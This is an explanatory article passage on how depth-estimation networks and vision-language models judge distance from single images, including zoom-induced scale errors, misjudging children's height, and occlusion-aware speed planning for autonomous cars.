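A parked car that hides a pedestrian's feet could cause a similar failure. If it hides the lowest 80 cm of the child 12 m away, the lowest visible part of the child is only 85 cm below the camera. A network that treated that part as the point of contact with the ground would put the child at 12 × 1.65 / 0.85 ≈ 23 m. Van Dijk and de Croon did not test partly hidden pedestrians, and they studied only one network trained on one dataset, so other networks may learn to use different depth cues.

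### Looking for cues inside newer networks

In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) looked for a wider range of cues in 20 large vision networks. Many had learned from ordinary pictures without any information about depth. The team froze each network and trained a small second network, called a probe, to answer a question related to one cue using the frozen network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, that activity must contain useful information about the cue.

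| Cue | What the probe had to do |
|---|---|
| Elevation | Find the horizon line |
| Light and shadow | Decide whether a shadow belongs to an object |
| Overlap | Decide whether something hides part of an object |
| Perspective | Find where parallel lines meet in the image |
| Size | Decide whether one object is larger than another in reality |
| Texture | Decide which of two patches on a textured surface is nearer |

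In the texture task, the team flipped images at random so that the higher patch was not always the more distant one. Otherwise a probe could have solved the task from vertical position alone.

The second version of Depth Anything had the best average across the six tasks. DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled pictures, and the image generator Stable Diffusion both ranked in the top five, so networks can pick up depth cues without training on depth. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, came last. No network did well on all six tasks, while the team members scored about 95% on a sample of the questions. Networks that had learned from several views of the same scene did best on texture, perhaps because they had to match small details of a surface between views.

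The size task is a limited test of familiar size because the team removed pairs of objects with similar volumes to avoid labelling errors. A probe could therefore do well by telling a car from a chair, without any information that would distinguish a child from an adult.

A network may also contain information that it does not use to estimate depth. Danier and colleagues found that networks which did better on the cues also tended to estimate depth better, but larger and better-trained networks might simply be better at both. They trained two networks, DINOv2 and CLIP, on the cue tasks and measured whether their depth estimates improved. When the new internal features were combined with the original ones, the share of pixels estimated within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth rose from 87.8% to 88.5% for DINOv2 and from 43.8% to 44.3% for CLIP. Adding random numbers instead did not help,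 so the cue training did contribute to these small gains. The new features alone gave slightly worse results on this test.

### When the higher object is nearer

Vision-language models are neural networks trained on images and text that can answer questions about a scene. In ordinary photographs, they can often tell which of two objects is farther away by choosing the one higher in the image. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, sorted the depth questions in two existing tests by whether this shortcut gives the right answer. In EmbSpatial-Bench, a test built from indoor scenes, the shortcut gives the right answer in 80.9% of questions and the wrong answer in 10.7%. In the rest, the two objects are at nearly the same height in the image. A model can therefore score well on such a test with little understanding of depth.

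All the models that Min and colleagues tested did worse when the shortcut of judging higher objects to be farther away gave the wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest model in this comparison, answered 73.3% of the EmbSpatial-Bench depth questions correctly when the farther object was higher, and 41.7% when it was lower. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 60.9% and 24.0% after extra training on two million spatial examples. These questions offer four choices, so 24% is about what guessing would give.

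In photographs, objects that break the rule may be difficult for other reasons, such as being small or partly hidden. Min and colleagues therefore generated pictures of a square tunnel with two objects on its inner surfaces. Each object could be placed at any of 16 positions around the walls, floor and ceiling without changing its distance from the camera. A distant object on the floor appears lower in the picture than a near one on the ceiling, so height is no longer a reliable cue to which is farther away. The team made 3,072 images and asked four yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the red cube was closer to the camera than the blue sphere. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

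| Model | Correct when the farther object is higher | Correct when the farther object is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, after extra training | 68.1% | 33.5% |
| Molmo-7B | 71.8% | 43.4% |
| Molmo-7B, after extra training | 79.5% | 67.3% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, after extra training | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| RoboRefer-2B | 95.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.2, default setting | 67.3% | 55.2% |
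| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 93.3% |

A score well below 50% means that a model is following a misleading cue, because guessing would score higher. The strongest models mostly avoided the shortcut, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better when the farther object was lower. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these scores do not show the best that such models can do.

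GPT-5.2 did much better when it reasoned before answering. People in the familiar-size experiments could likewise infer a distance when they had time to think, even if the object did not look that far away. A car that relied on such reasoning would have to finish it in time to brake.

Min and colleagues tested apparent size in the same tunnel. They kept the distances fixed while making the farther object larger and the nearer one smaller, and scored each model by the probability it gave to the correct answer. After the extra training, Molmo-7B averaged 0.89 when the farther object was smaller, but 0.64 when it was three times as large as the nearer one. NVILA-Lite-2B fell from 0.90 to 0.69, and RoboRefer-2B from 0.80 to 0.74. The published size results do not include Qwen3-VL-235B, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

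The extra training made Molmo-7B more accurate overall but also more dependent on size. The difference between its two scores rose from 0.06 to 0.25. The experiment shows that some models treat a larger image as a sign of a nearer object. People use the same rule of thumb when they expect a large, distant object to reach them before a small, near one. The experiment does not test whether the models know how large things are, because the objects were plain cubes and spheres with no usual size.

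The team also examined how the models represent depth internally. They asked about two objects, asked again with the objects swapped, and subtracted one pattern of internal activity from the other. Averaged over many images, the result is a direction in the space of possible activity patterns that stands for "far", "close", "above" or "below". The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Min and colleagues combined four cosines into an index of how far the model confuses height with distance:

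index = ¼ × [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

The index is 0 if the model represents height and distance independently. It was 0.55 for NVILA-Lite-2B after the extra training and 0.36 for RoboRefer-2B, which is built on the same base model. RoboRefer-2B was also more accurate on the EmbSpatial-Bench questions where the shortcut fails (59.7% against 41.1%). But it was trained on about ten times as many examples, some with depth measurements, so the comparison can't show that representing height and distance more separately caused the better answers.

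### Do networks make the mistakes people make?

If networks and people use the same cues and expectations, they should tend to misjudge the same things. In *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) compared 64 depth networks with 742 people on 654 photographs of indoor scenes. The participants estimated the distance in metres to eight marked points in each photograph they saw.

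People overestimated short distances and underestimated long ones. The curve that best fits their average judgements is

judged distance = 2.37 × (true distance)^0.543 − 0.808

A point 2 m away seemed about 2.6 m away, and one 10 m away seemed about 7.5 m away. People also judged points low in the picture to be nearer than they were. According to a model that Kubota and Fukiage fitted to the judgements, a point at the bottom edge would seem over four metres closer than one at the top edge at the same true distance. They fitted four parameters per picture to only eight points, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain.

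Most of the networks that give distances in metres also compressed long distances, but less than people did. People and networks may make this error for different reasons. When the evidence is weak, people may rely on a prior that favours nearer distances, as in the dark-room experiments. A network might learn such a prior too, but its training could also penalize long-range errors only lightly. With the stereo cameras described earlier, underestimating a distance by 10 m changes the disparity by 1.3 pixels at 60 m but by 15 pixels at 22 m.

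Most networks showed only a slight tendency to place low points too near, and some trained on driving scenes showed the opposite. In this respect, the vision-language models that chose the higher object as the farther one seem more like people than the specialised depth networks do. Min and colleagues did not test people in the tunnel, so it is not known whether people would make the same mistakes there.

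To compare errors as a whole, Kubota and Fukiage had to allow for the fact that people and a good network will agree about many distances simply because both are roughly right. They used partial correlation, which first uses a straight line to predict each set of judgements from the true distances. It then measures whether the differences from these predictions match, so that points one observer places farther away than predicted are also points the other places farther away than predicted. A value of 1 means that the differences match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The formula is

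partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₜ × r₂ₜ) / √((1 − r₁ₜ²) × (1 − r₂ₜ²))

where r₁₂ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of judgements, and r₁ₜ and r₂ₜ are their correlations with the true distances. Kubota and Fukiage repeatedly divided their participants at random into two groups and averaged the judgements in each. The two averages had a correlation of 0.895 with each other and 0.674 with the true distances, so the partial correlation was (0.895 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454) = 0.81. People therefore share many of their mistakes.

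Most networks scored only 0.15 to 0.2 against people, and the best scored about 0.4. The human figure of 0.81 comes from group averages, which remove much of the noise in individual answers. Two individual participants matched at only 0.51 on average. That is still higher than the best network's score, even though the networks were compared with group averages, which favoured them. Among the 31 networks that give distances in metres, two networks matched at 0.42 on average, while a network and people matched at 0.19. Networks therefore share mistakes that people do not make.

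### More accurate, but not more human

Kubota and Fukiage then built a larger benchmark that includes streets. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) compares 69 networks with people on 652 driving scenes from KITTI and 654 indoor scenes, each with 16 marked points. There were 1,547 participants for the driving scenes and 1,483 for the indoor ones, after excluding people whose answers differed greatly from everyone else's.

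The partial correlation between two halves of the participants was 0.887 for driving scenes and 0.923 for indoor scenes. A standard correction, which estimates how reliable the full group's average is, raises these figures to 0.94 and 0.96. Most networks shared some errors with people, but all scored well below the human figures.

In both kinds of scene, networks of intermediate accuracy erred most like people. The most accurate networks made errors more like each other's than like people's, even when their designs and training differed. This complicates a result of the first study, in which more accurate networks seemed more human-like once the analysis separated their errors into stretching, shifting and tilting of the scene. The raw errors in that study showed no clear relation between accuracy and similarity to people.

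Networks that made human-like errors on indoor scenes did not necessarily make them on driving scenes. The correlation between networks' scores for similarity to people on the two sets of scenes was only 0.28. No type of training or network design consistently produced human-like errors. Some networks trained on video or stereo pairs scored fairly well, but others trained in similar ways did not.

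The comparison ignores errors in overall scale, which matter greatly to a driver. Some networks do not give distances in metres, so Kubota and Fukiage first stretched and shifted every set of estimates, including people's, to fit the true distances in each image as closely as possible. Suppose three objects are 10, 20 and 30 m away and a network puts them at 20, 40 and 60 m. Halving every estimate removes the whole error, and the network appears perfect. A car can't make this correction on the road because it would need to know the true distances already. Other tests are needed to check whether networks get the overall scale right, such as enlarging a picture digitally to see whether the network's distance estimates shrink.

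Stretching and shifting also can't remove errors that follow a curve. If people and a network both compress long distances, that shared curve can make them look more alike, even if the network's compression comes only from how engineers trained it. Kubota and Fukiage acknowledge that a network may reproduce human errors while using different cues, and suggest altering individual cues to test this.

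The human judgements have limits too. Participants looked with both eyes at a picture on a screen and imagined standing where the camera had been. The driving scenes were still images about 19 cm wide and 6 cm high, whereas a driver on a real street has motion parallax and a full-sized view. The marked points were scattered at random over the scene, so probably few of them were on pedestrians.

Still, the experiments all show that a network can be accurate without judging depth as people do. MonoDepth located cars well without using their apparent size. This can be reasonable, because vertical position is a sound guide on a flat road, and a network that made the same errors as people would be less accurate. But such a network can fail in scenes that people find easy. It can overlook a fridge in the road because the fridge has no shadow, which an attentive driver would not do. Engineers therefore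 can't rely on their own sense of which scenes are difficult when they decide what to test.

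## Do depth networks know how large things really are?

A depth network can get the layout of a scene right and still make a scale error, which makes every distance too long or too short by the same factor. If a network overestimates all distances by 25%, it places a child who is 12 m away at 15 m. At 30 km/h, a driver who reacts in one second needs 13.3 m to stop, so the car cannot stop before reaching the child, although the network's estimate suggests that it can.

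To work out distance in metres from a single image, a network needs the camera's focal length and one real length to set the scale. On a flat road, that length can be the camera's height above the ground. With the focal length and the height, the network can work out how far away an object is without using its real size, as long as the image shows where the object touches the ground. If the camera is unknown, the network has to estimate the focal length and use the real size of something in the picture to set the scale.

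### What digital zoom does to a picture

In *Zoom In, Scale Out*, Noor and Arifin (2026) tested whether depth networks account for the camera's focal length. They cropped photographs and enlarged the crops to the original size, as a phone does when it zooms digitally. Apart from some lost detail, the result matches a photograph taken from the same place at a longer focal length. The objects are no nearer, so a network should estimate the same distances as before. If it also estimates the focal length, that estimate should be multiplied by the zoom factor s.

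Suppose a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels photographs a pedestrian 1.7 m tall from 30 m away. The pedestrian's image is 41 pixels tall, and a 2× zoom makes it 82 pixels tall. A network that uses the new focal length of 1,440 pixels still estimates 30 m, but one that keeps using 720 estimates 15 m.

Noor and Arifin describe a network's response with two exponents, α for distance and β for focal length:

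distance after zoom = distance before zoom × s^(−α)

estimated focal length after zoom = estimated focal length before zoom × s^β

The correct values are α = 0 and β = 1. If α is 1, a 2× zoom halves every estimated distance, as if the camera had moved closer.

Knowing how tall people are does not reveal the zoom. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears f × X / Z pixels from the centre of the picture. After the zoom, it appears at

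s × f × X / Z = f × X / (Z / s)

The right-hand side describes an unzoomed picture of a scene in which every distance ahead is s times shorter. The zoomed photograph is therefore identical to an ordinary photograph of a scene squashed in depth. After a 2× zoom, the squashed scene contains a pedestrian of normal height 15 m away. A car that points away from the camera has its normal width but is 2.25 m long instead of 4.5 m. The road is still flat and just as far below the camera, so an object's vertical position doesn't reveal the zoom either. The network has to detect the zoom from distorted shapes, such as a car that is too short for its width or a square corner that no longer looks square. If the picture shows only a flat wall facing the camera, nothing in it can reveal the zoom.

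### Networks that mistake zooming for moving closer

Noor and Arifin ran most of their networks on 800 photographs of rooms, streets and other outdoor scenes, with zooms of up to 3×. The last column of the table, calculated from α, shows where a network would put a point after a 3× zoom if it had put that point at 30 m before the zoom.

| Network | Information about the camera | α | β | 30 m becomes |
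|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, small version | None | 0.95 | – | 11 m |
| ZoeDepth | None | 0.61 | – | 15 m |
| DA3-Nested | Its own estimate | 0.56 | 0.39 | 16 m |
| MoGe-2 | Its own estimate | 0.36 | 0.56 | 20 m |
| UniDepthV2 | Its own estimate | 0.34 | 0.45 | 21 m |
| Depth Pro | Its own estimate | 0.31 | 0.65 | 21 m |
| Depth Pro | True focal length | −0.03 | – | 31 m |
| DA3-Nested | True focal length | −0.04 | – | 31 m |
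| Metric3D v2 | True focal length | −0.07 | – | 32 m |
| Metric3D v2 | Focal length from before the zoom | 0.93 | – | 11 m |

Depth Anything V2 responded to digital zoom almost exactly as if the camera had moved closer. Lost detail does not explain this, because adding the same amount of blur as a 2× zoom changed the network's distance estimates by only 1.3%. A real zoom lens had the same effect as digital zoom in 50 scenes photographed from a tripod.

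Noor and Arifin attribute the error to apparent size. When they removed a crop's surroundings without enlarging the crop, Depth Anything V2's distance estimates fell by only 4%. Enlarging the crop then cut them to 58%. But enlargement also moves the base of an object farther from the horizon in the picture. A network that relied on vertical position, as MonoDepth did, would produce the same error, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two cues.

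Most of the networks that estimate the focal length did better, but a 3× zoom raised the estimates of Depth Pro, MoGe-2 and UniDepthV2 by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.1. Noor and Arifin explain this with a prior about cameras. If a picture gives only weak evidence of an unusual focal length, a network makes the smallest average error by staying close to the cameras in its training data. With focal lengths expressed as logarithms, the best estimate is

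estimate = μ + ρ × (x − μ), where ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here x is the focal length that the picture suggests, μ is the average in training, τ is the spread of the training cameras and σ is the typical error of the evidence. Bayes' rule weights depth cues by reliability in the same way, and β should equal ρ. With Depth Pro's β of 0.65, a 2× zoom would raise an estimate of 720 pixels to 1,130 instead of 1,440. The pedestrian 30 m away would then appear to be 23.5 m away.

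Depth Pro and DA3-Nested calculate depth in metres by multiplying their focal-length estimate by another output that does not depend on the camera. When Noor and Arifin replaced the estimate with the true focal length, the effect of the zoom almost disappeared. But on unzoomed photographs, using the true value made both networks less accurate overall. Depth Pro's typical scale error rose from about 15% to 21%, and DA3-Nested's rose from 10% to 36%, but on the KITTI street scenes Depth Pro's error fell from 12% to 7%.

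Noor and Arifin also trained Depth Anything V2 to give the same distances before and after a zoom. The network learned to treat blur as a sign of zooming, so blurring a street scene alone changed the network's distance estimates by about 30%. Extra training on blurred pictures mostly removed this shortcut and reduced α on street scenes to 0.05, but made the network less accurate on ordinary street photographs.

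### Do familiar objects set the scale?

Noor and Arifin also looked for signs that networks use familiar size. They divided 429 images into objects, such as people, cars and chairs, and surfaces, such as walls, floors and roads. They reasoned that if familiar objects anchored the scale, zooming should change the distances of objects less than those of surfaces. It changed the distances of objects slightly more, so they found no sign of such anchoring. For Depth Anything V2, α was 1.07 for objects and 1.01 for surfaces, and the differences for Depth Pro and MoGe-2 were similarly small.

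This check could easily miss a network that uses familiar size. If a network has learned how tall people are but assumes a fixed focal length, a 2× zoom will make it place a person at half the distance. Such a network would therefore have an α near 1 for people. A network might also use the objects it recognises to set one scale for the whole picture, in which case its estimated distances to the walls would change along with those to the people.

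Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, tested 11 network designs on 4,406 photographs of everyday scenes from seven datasets. They ran seven of the designs both with and without the true camera settings, for 18 evaluations in all. A network failed on a photograph if fewer than half of its distance estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. If the child is 12 m away, an estimate of 15 m is at the upper limit of that range.

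The lowest failure rate was 7.7%, for MoGe-3 with the true camera settings, and the highest was 44.0%, for Depth Pro without them. In 78.8% of the failures, the layout was intact and only the scale was wrong. Multiplying all the distances in a picture by the best single factor would have turned 98.3% of failures into passes, but finding that factor requires the true distances.

The failures were spread unevenly across the datasets. MoGe-3 with the true settings failed on only 0.3% of the KITTI street scenes, and no more than five of the 11 designs failed on any KITTI image. Most of the images on which at least six designs failed came from HAMMER, a set of indoor table scenes. DDAD, another set of driving scenes, was harder than KITTI, and the layout was also wrong in nearly half of the failures on it.

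Jiang and colleagues used HAMMER to test directly whether objects help. In each of six scenes, a robot arm had moved a camera along the same path twice, once with objects on the table and once without. They compared 371 pairs of pictures. Adding objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 networks, and their average failure rate fell from 49% to 30%. The improvement was almost the same when measured only on the background, so the objects had changed the estimated scale of the whole picture. The evidence is modest because there were only six scenes. If objects made no difference, an average improvement this large would occur about 3% of the time.

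The objects may instead have helped by shortening the distance estimates, which fell by roughly 11% to 19% in all 11 networks. Most of the networks had overestimated distances on the empty tables, so shorter estimates were usually more accurate. The exception, MetricAnything-DepthMap, had already been underestimating, and the objects made its estimates less accurate. If the networks had recognised the objects and used their true sizes, their estimates should have moved towards the true distances, whether they had been too long or too short.

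Objects also add texture and structure to a scene, and texture alone can affect the scale that networks estimate. Jiang and colleagues compared recordings of plain boards with recordings of boards covered in posters or printed wrapping. The average scale error of all 11 networks was larger with the printed boards, which the networks typically placed at about half their true distance. A poster can be any size, so it gives little reliable information about scale. However, the camera movements also differed between recordings, so the printing may not have caused the whole difference.

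The two studies therefore don't conflict. Jiang and colleagues found that objects can shift the scale of a whole picture, and Noor and Arifin found that zooming can change objects and walls equally. Neither result shows that a network has learned the sizes of particular things. A better test would replace a familiar object with a larger or smaller copy and change nothing else, as Ittelson did with playing cards.

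### Depth in flat pictures

Printed patterns can also make a network predict shapes that aren't there. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements that give a strong impression of depth on a flat or gently curved surface. About 80% were outdoors and 40% were on pedestrian walkways. They cropped each picture four ways, removing some or all of the surroundings.

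In one example, Depth Anything V2 correctly depicted a painted stretch of road as flat when the whole street was visible. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it only the painted part, its depth map contained large obstacles. Five other networks, including Depth Pro and MiDaS, also produced false shapes from such pictures. The researchers scored the false structure by how sharply the estimated depth bent within the painted area. Depth Anything V2 scored about 861 on the illusions and 54 on versions edited to remove them.

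People see depth in street art too, but someone who walks past a painted hole soon notices that its near and far edges move together, as marks on a flat surface do. A network that receives one photograph lacks this evidence. A second camera provides it, and Nguyen and colleagues note that ordinary two-camera methods handle richly textured illusions very well.

### How precisely height can locate a pedestrian

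Even a network that knows the average height of adults can't locate every adult precisely. Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi (2019), in *MonoLoco*, calculated the error that results from assuming that everyone has the same height:

error = true distance × |1 − assumed height / true height|

*Perceiving Humans* (Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020) uses a study of 63,000 European adults, in which men averaged 178 cm and women 165 cm, each with a standard deviation of about 7 cm. If a network assumes the overall average of 171.5 cm, it will place a 158 cm tall woman at 21.7 m when she is 20 m away. Averaged over people of different heights, the error at 20 m is about 1 m, according to the paper. The error grows in proportion to distance, so at 40 m it is about 2 m.

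This limit applies only to estimates based on height alone. A network could do better by using the road surface or by recognising that someone is young. The calculation also excludes children under 14, the age at which boys have reached about 90% of their adult height and girls about 95%. If a network assumes that a child 1.2 m tall is of average adult height, it will overestimate the child's distance by 43%, or 8.6 m at a distance of 20 m.

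The MonoLoco network uses only the positions of a person's joints in the image, with no information about the ground, and gives both a best estimate of distance and a range of likely distances. On clearly visible pedestrians in KITTI, its average error was 0.94 m, compared with 0.62 m for the calculated limit. MonoDepth, the network that ignored the apparent size of cars, had an error of 1.48 m on the same people.

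These averages are weak evidence about how well the methods work for children. In *MonStereo*, Bertoni, Kreiss and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that their earlier method, MonoLoco, fails for children and very tall people, and that this problem is hard to see in KITTI because the dataset contains only a few scenes from one city. They therefore added artificial examples of people between 1.2 and 2 m tall to the training data. They also gave the new network a second camera, which makes it possible to measure distance without assuming a person's height. For the KITTI pedestrians that each method detected, the average error was 0.34 m with two cameras and 0.93 m for MonoLoco.

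*MetricPose* (Zhu, Modi and colleagues, 2026) shows that SAM 3D Body, a recent network that reconstructs people's bodies from single photographs, can badly misplace a small person. In recordings of toddlers and adults together, the network's average error in joint position was 2.0 m for the toddlers and 0.11 m for the adults. One would expect this difference if the network assumes that people are adult-sized.

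In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues placed a 1.12 m tall figure 5 m from the camera, and SAM 3D Body's distance estimates were off by 4.2 to 4.5 m. Treating the figure as a 1.7 m adult would put it 7.6 m away, an error of 2.6 m, so a wrong assumption about height probably explains only part of the error. Further training on other recordings of people reduced the error only to about 3.6 m.

Networks can also make adults too small. *Comparing Monocular and Multi-View 3D Pedestrian Reconstruction Strategies for Urban Intersection Sensing* (2026) describes a method that reconstructed pedestrians about 30 m from a camera. The reconstructions had a median height of 1.33 m, compared with adult averages of 1.75 m for men and 1.61 m for women.

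Engineers can instead build an assumed height into the software. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) describes a system that assumes every pedestrian is 1.83 m tall and calculates their distance from their height in the image. It then compares that distance with the nearest surface that Depth Anything V2 finds in the same part of the picture. If the surface is much closer than the calculated distance, something is probably hiding part of the person. But the system would calculate a distance of 18.3 m for a child 1.2 m tall who is 12 m away, so it could mistake a fully visible child for an adult partly hidden by something nearer.

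### If people can drive by sight, are cameras enough?

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, is the best-known advocate of driving with cameras alone. In 2021 he wrote that cameras and artificial neural networks are the "only way to achieve generalized solution to self-driving", because people drive with eyes and biological neural networks (quoted by Contrary Research). On an earnings call about the last quarter of 2024, he said the road system "was designed for passive optical neural nets" (quoted by Finviz). He has also argued that a car with eight cameras should do dramatically better than a person with two eyes (AI Magazine, 2025).

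Human drivers show that light carries enough information to drive at least as well as people do. This doesn't show that cameras are the only way to do so, because other methods may also work. It also doesn't show that a particular network can extract the information. People use a lifetime of experience to interpret what they see, while the networks in these studies often lack equivalent knowledge or apply it wrongly to children.

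Critics also object to relying on one kind of sensor. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes an older consensus that automated vehicles need cameras, lidar and radar because each can make up for the others' weaknesses. Electrek replies to Musk that every sensor has noise and that "redundancy reduces uncertainty". In RMIT's *Tesla under US road safety investigation ahead of 2026 fully driverless vehicles*, Reza Hoseinnezhad, a professor of autonomous systems, accepts that people navigate using only their eyes but calls the camera-only approach "fundamentally flawed". At the time, the US road safety agency was investigating Tesla's driving software after a car killed a pedestrian in poor visibility. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, although fog can interfere with it.

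Tesla removed radar from some of its cars in 2021. Musk had asked in a tweet, quoted in *tesla all in for computer vision*, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" For distances, the weighting rule for depth cues combines the two. If a camera measures a car's distance as 34 m with a typical error of 3 m, radar measures it as 30 m with a typical error of 0.5 m, and the errors are independent, the best estimate is 30.1 m. Musk argued that vision is much more precise than radar. If so, the rule would give vision more weight, but radar would still improve the estimate a little. His question is harder to answer when one sensor detects an object and the other detects nothing.

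The failures on single photographs are not a fair test of a camera-only car, because engineers measure the focal length of its cameras and the car does not have to guess it. They still have to update that value if the software crops or enlarges a picture, since Metric3D v2 did about as badly as Depth Anything V2 when it used an out-of-date focal length. Even with the true camera settings and the largest available version of each network, Jiang and colleagues found failure rates of 8.0% or more.

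A car's cameras are also at a known height. In the simulation by Zhu and colleagues, knowing the exact position of the ground reduced the error for the small figure from about 3.6 m to 0.8 m when the camera was 1.2 m high. In recordings of pedestrians from fixed cameras, *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) found average position errors of 0.5 to 0.6 m with a calibrated ground plane and 0.7 to 0.8 m with Depth Anything V2 after calibration. But the ground method produced a position for only 40% of the samples in one scene and 16% in the other, because it needed a clear view of particular body parts.

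Motion parallax and the growth of a pedestrian's image provide further evidence. Both cues need several frames, so they help least when a child has just come into view.

Two cameras can measure distance immediately, but their precision falls quickly with range. With the cameras used for KITTI, a one-pixel error in matching the two images changes the measured distance by about 0.4 m at 12 m. Bertoni and colleagues calculate that it changes the measured distance by 4.5 m at 40 m. The MonStereo network's average error was 0.38 m for pedestrians 10 to 20 m away and 1.63 m for those 30 to 50 m away.

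A sensor that measures distance directly removes most of the uncertainty about size. When Zhu and colleagues gave their network exact depth measurements in the simulation, its error for the small figure fell to about 7 cm at every distance from 2 to 5 m, even when the feet were outside the picture. For the toddlers in the real recordings, measured depth reduced the average joint error from 2.0 m to 0.10 m. These tests were at short range and did not compare cameras with lidar on a road, where fewer laser pulses hit a distant pedestrian. But lidar has the same basic advantage, because an echo takes as long to return from a child as from an adult at the same distance.

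## How can a vehicle be programmed to allow for hidden road users?

No sensor on a car can detect a child behind a parked van, so engineers can program the car to allow for someone being there. The simplest methods need only a maximum pedestrian speed. Others also use the chance that someone is there, the harm a collision would do, or clues from other drivers' behavior.

Suppose a car is about to pass a van parked outside a school. A child may be standing just in front of the van, out of sight. As in the earlier examples, the car's system reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s².

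### Imagined pedestrians and worst-case sets

The most cautious method treats every blind area as occupied. The software places imagined pedestrians at its edge and calculates their reachable set, which is everywhere they could get to within a given time. For the van, it works like this:

1. Trace the sensors' lines of sight and mark the space around the van that none of them reaches.
2. Place imagined pedestrians along the boundary of that space, where a real one could appear soonest.
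3. For each moment of the planned drive, widen the occupied area by the farthest a pedestrian could have moved.
4. Check that the car stays out of this area, or could stop before reaching anyone who appears.
5. If the plan fails, try a lower speed or a path farther from the van, and repeat as the view changes.

*OA-MPC* (2022) expands the boundary line into a rounded strip that widens with time. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) divides the ground into a grid and marks every cell a hidden pedestrian could reach. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) considers only pedestrians who break the traffic rules, because they can reach everywhere law-abiding pedestrians can.

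A short calculation shows what this means for speed. Suppose the child can move at speed w and has to cross a gap g between the van and the car's path. The child gets there g/w seconds after coming into view. If the car is too close to stop, it has to be past that point by then. The worst case is a car just inside its stopping distance, which takes t + v/(2a) seconds to cover at a steady speed v. The highest safe speed is therefore

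v = 2a × (g/w − t)

| Child's assumed top speed | 1 m gap | 1.5 m gap | 2 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 18 km/h | 35 km/h | 52 km/h |
| 2 m/s (hurrying) | 10 km/h | 23 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 3 m/s (running) | 2 km/h | 10 km/h | 18 km/h |

If the car allows for a running child and the street leaves a gap of only 1 m, it has to crawl past every parked van. With a gap of 0.8 m, the child could reach the car's path before the system reacts, so no speed is safe. The calculation of these speeds does not cover a child who runs into the side of the car.

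The method is safe under its assumptions because a real pedestrian is always inside the set. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) proves that its version avoids collisions for all the hidden movements its prediction covers. This version is a safety filter, software that checks another planner's commands and changes them if necessary. In a test with small wheeled robots, a wall hid one robot from another. The approaching robot reacted too late and hit the other when its filter ignored hidden obstacles, but with OcclusionCBF it steered away before the other robot became visible. The proof no longer applies if a child runs faster than the software assumes. Even stopping may not be enough, since other traffic can still hit a stationary car, as *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) points out.

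Engineers can make the method less slow without giving up the guarantee. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) suggests tracking blind areas over time. If the car's sensors showed that a space was empty one second ago, someone with a top speed of 2 m/s can have moved at most 2 m into it since.

The car can also take account of what it will see next. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, describe a planner that considers both the worst case and a hoped-for case in which nobody emerges. The car can keep its speed as long as it will still be able to respond safely if someone appears. The planner's safety guarantee covers hidden road users who obey the traffic rules, so it may not cover a child who dashes into the road. It also assumes that the car detects everything in view.

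### How the best speed depends on the chance of a pedestrian

A worst-case set treats a van on an empty street the same as a van outside a school, because someone could be behind either. To treat them differently, the software needs an estimate of how likely it is that someone will step out, and a way to weigh an injury against a delay.

The following example is illustrative. On an ordinary street, the chance that a person steps out as the car passes is 1 in 100,000. At school drop-off it is 1 in 500. In both places the speed limit is 30 km/h and the car has 50 m to cover. Anyone who steps out does so at a random distance of up to 20 m ahead. Injury cost rises with the square of the impact speed, and hitting someone at 30 km/h counts as much as 100 hours of delay. Averaged over the possible distances, the injury cost if someone steps out is

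100 hours × (t × v³ + v⁴ / (4a)) / (20 × 8.33²)

with v in metres per second. The software multiplies this by the chance of someone stepping out and adds the driving time.

| Speed | Driving time | Average injury cost if someone steps out | Total cost, ordinary street | Total cost, school drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 18.0 s | 0.6 hours | 18.0 s | 22.4 s |
| 15 km/h | 12.0 s | 2.3 hours | 12.1 s | 28.8 s |
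| 20 km/h | 9.0 s | 6.2 hours | 9.2 s | 53.3 s |
| 30 km/h | 6.0 s | 24.9 hours | 6.9 s | 185.3 s |

The best choice is to drive at the speed limit on the ordinary street and to slow to about 10 km/h at school drop-off, even though the road, the van and the car are the same.

Most people would say that injuring a child is far worse than 100 hours of delay. If it counts as 10,000 hours, the best speeds fall to about 12 km/h on the ordinary street and 3.5 km/h at the school, but the ratio between them hardly changes. The expected harm from injury rises so steeply with speed that, ignoring the speed limit, a risk 200 times as high reduces the best speed only to about a third.

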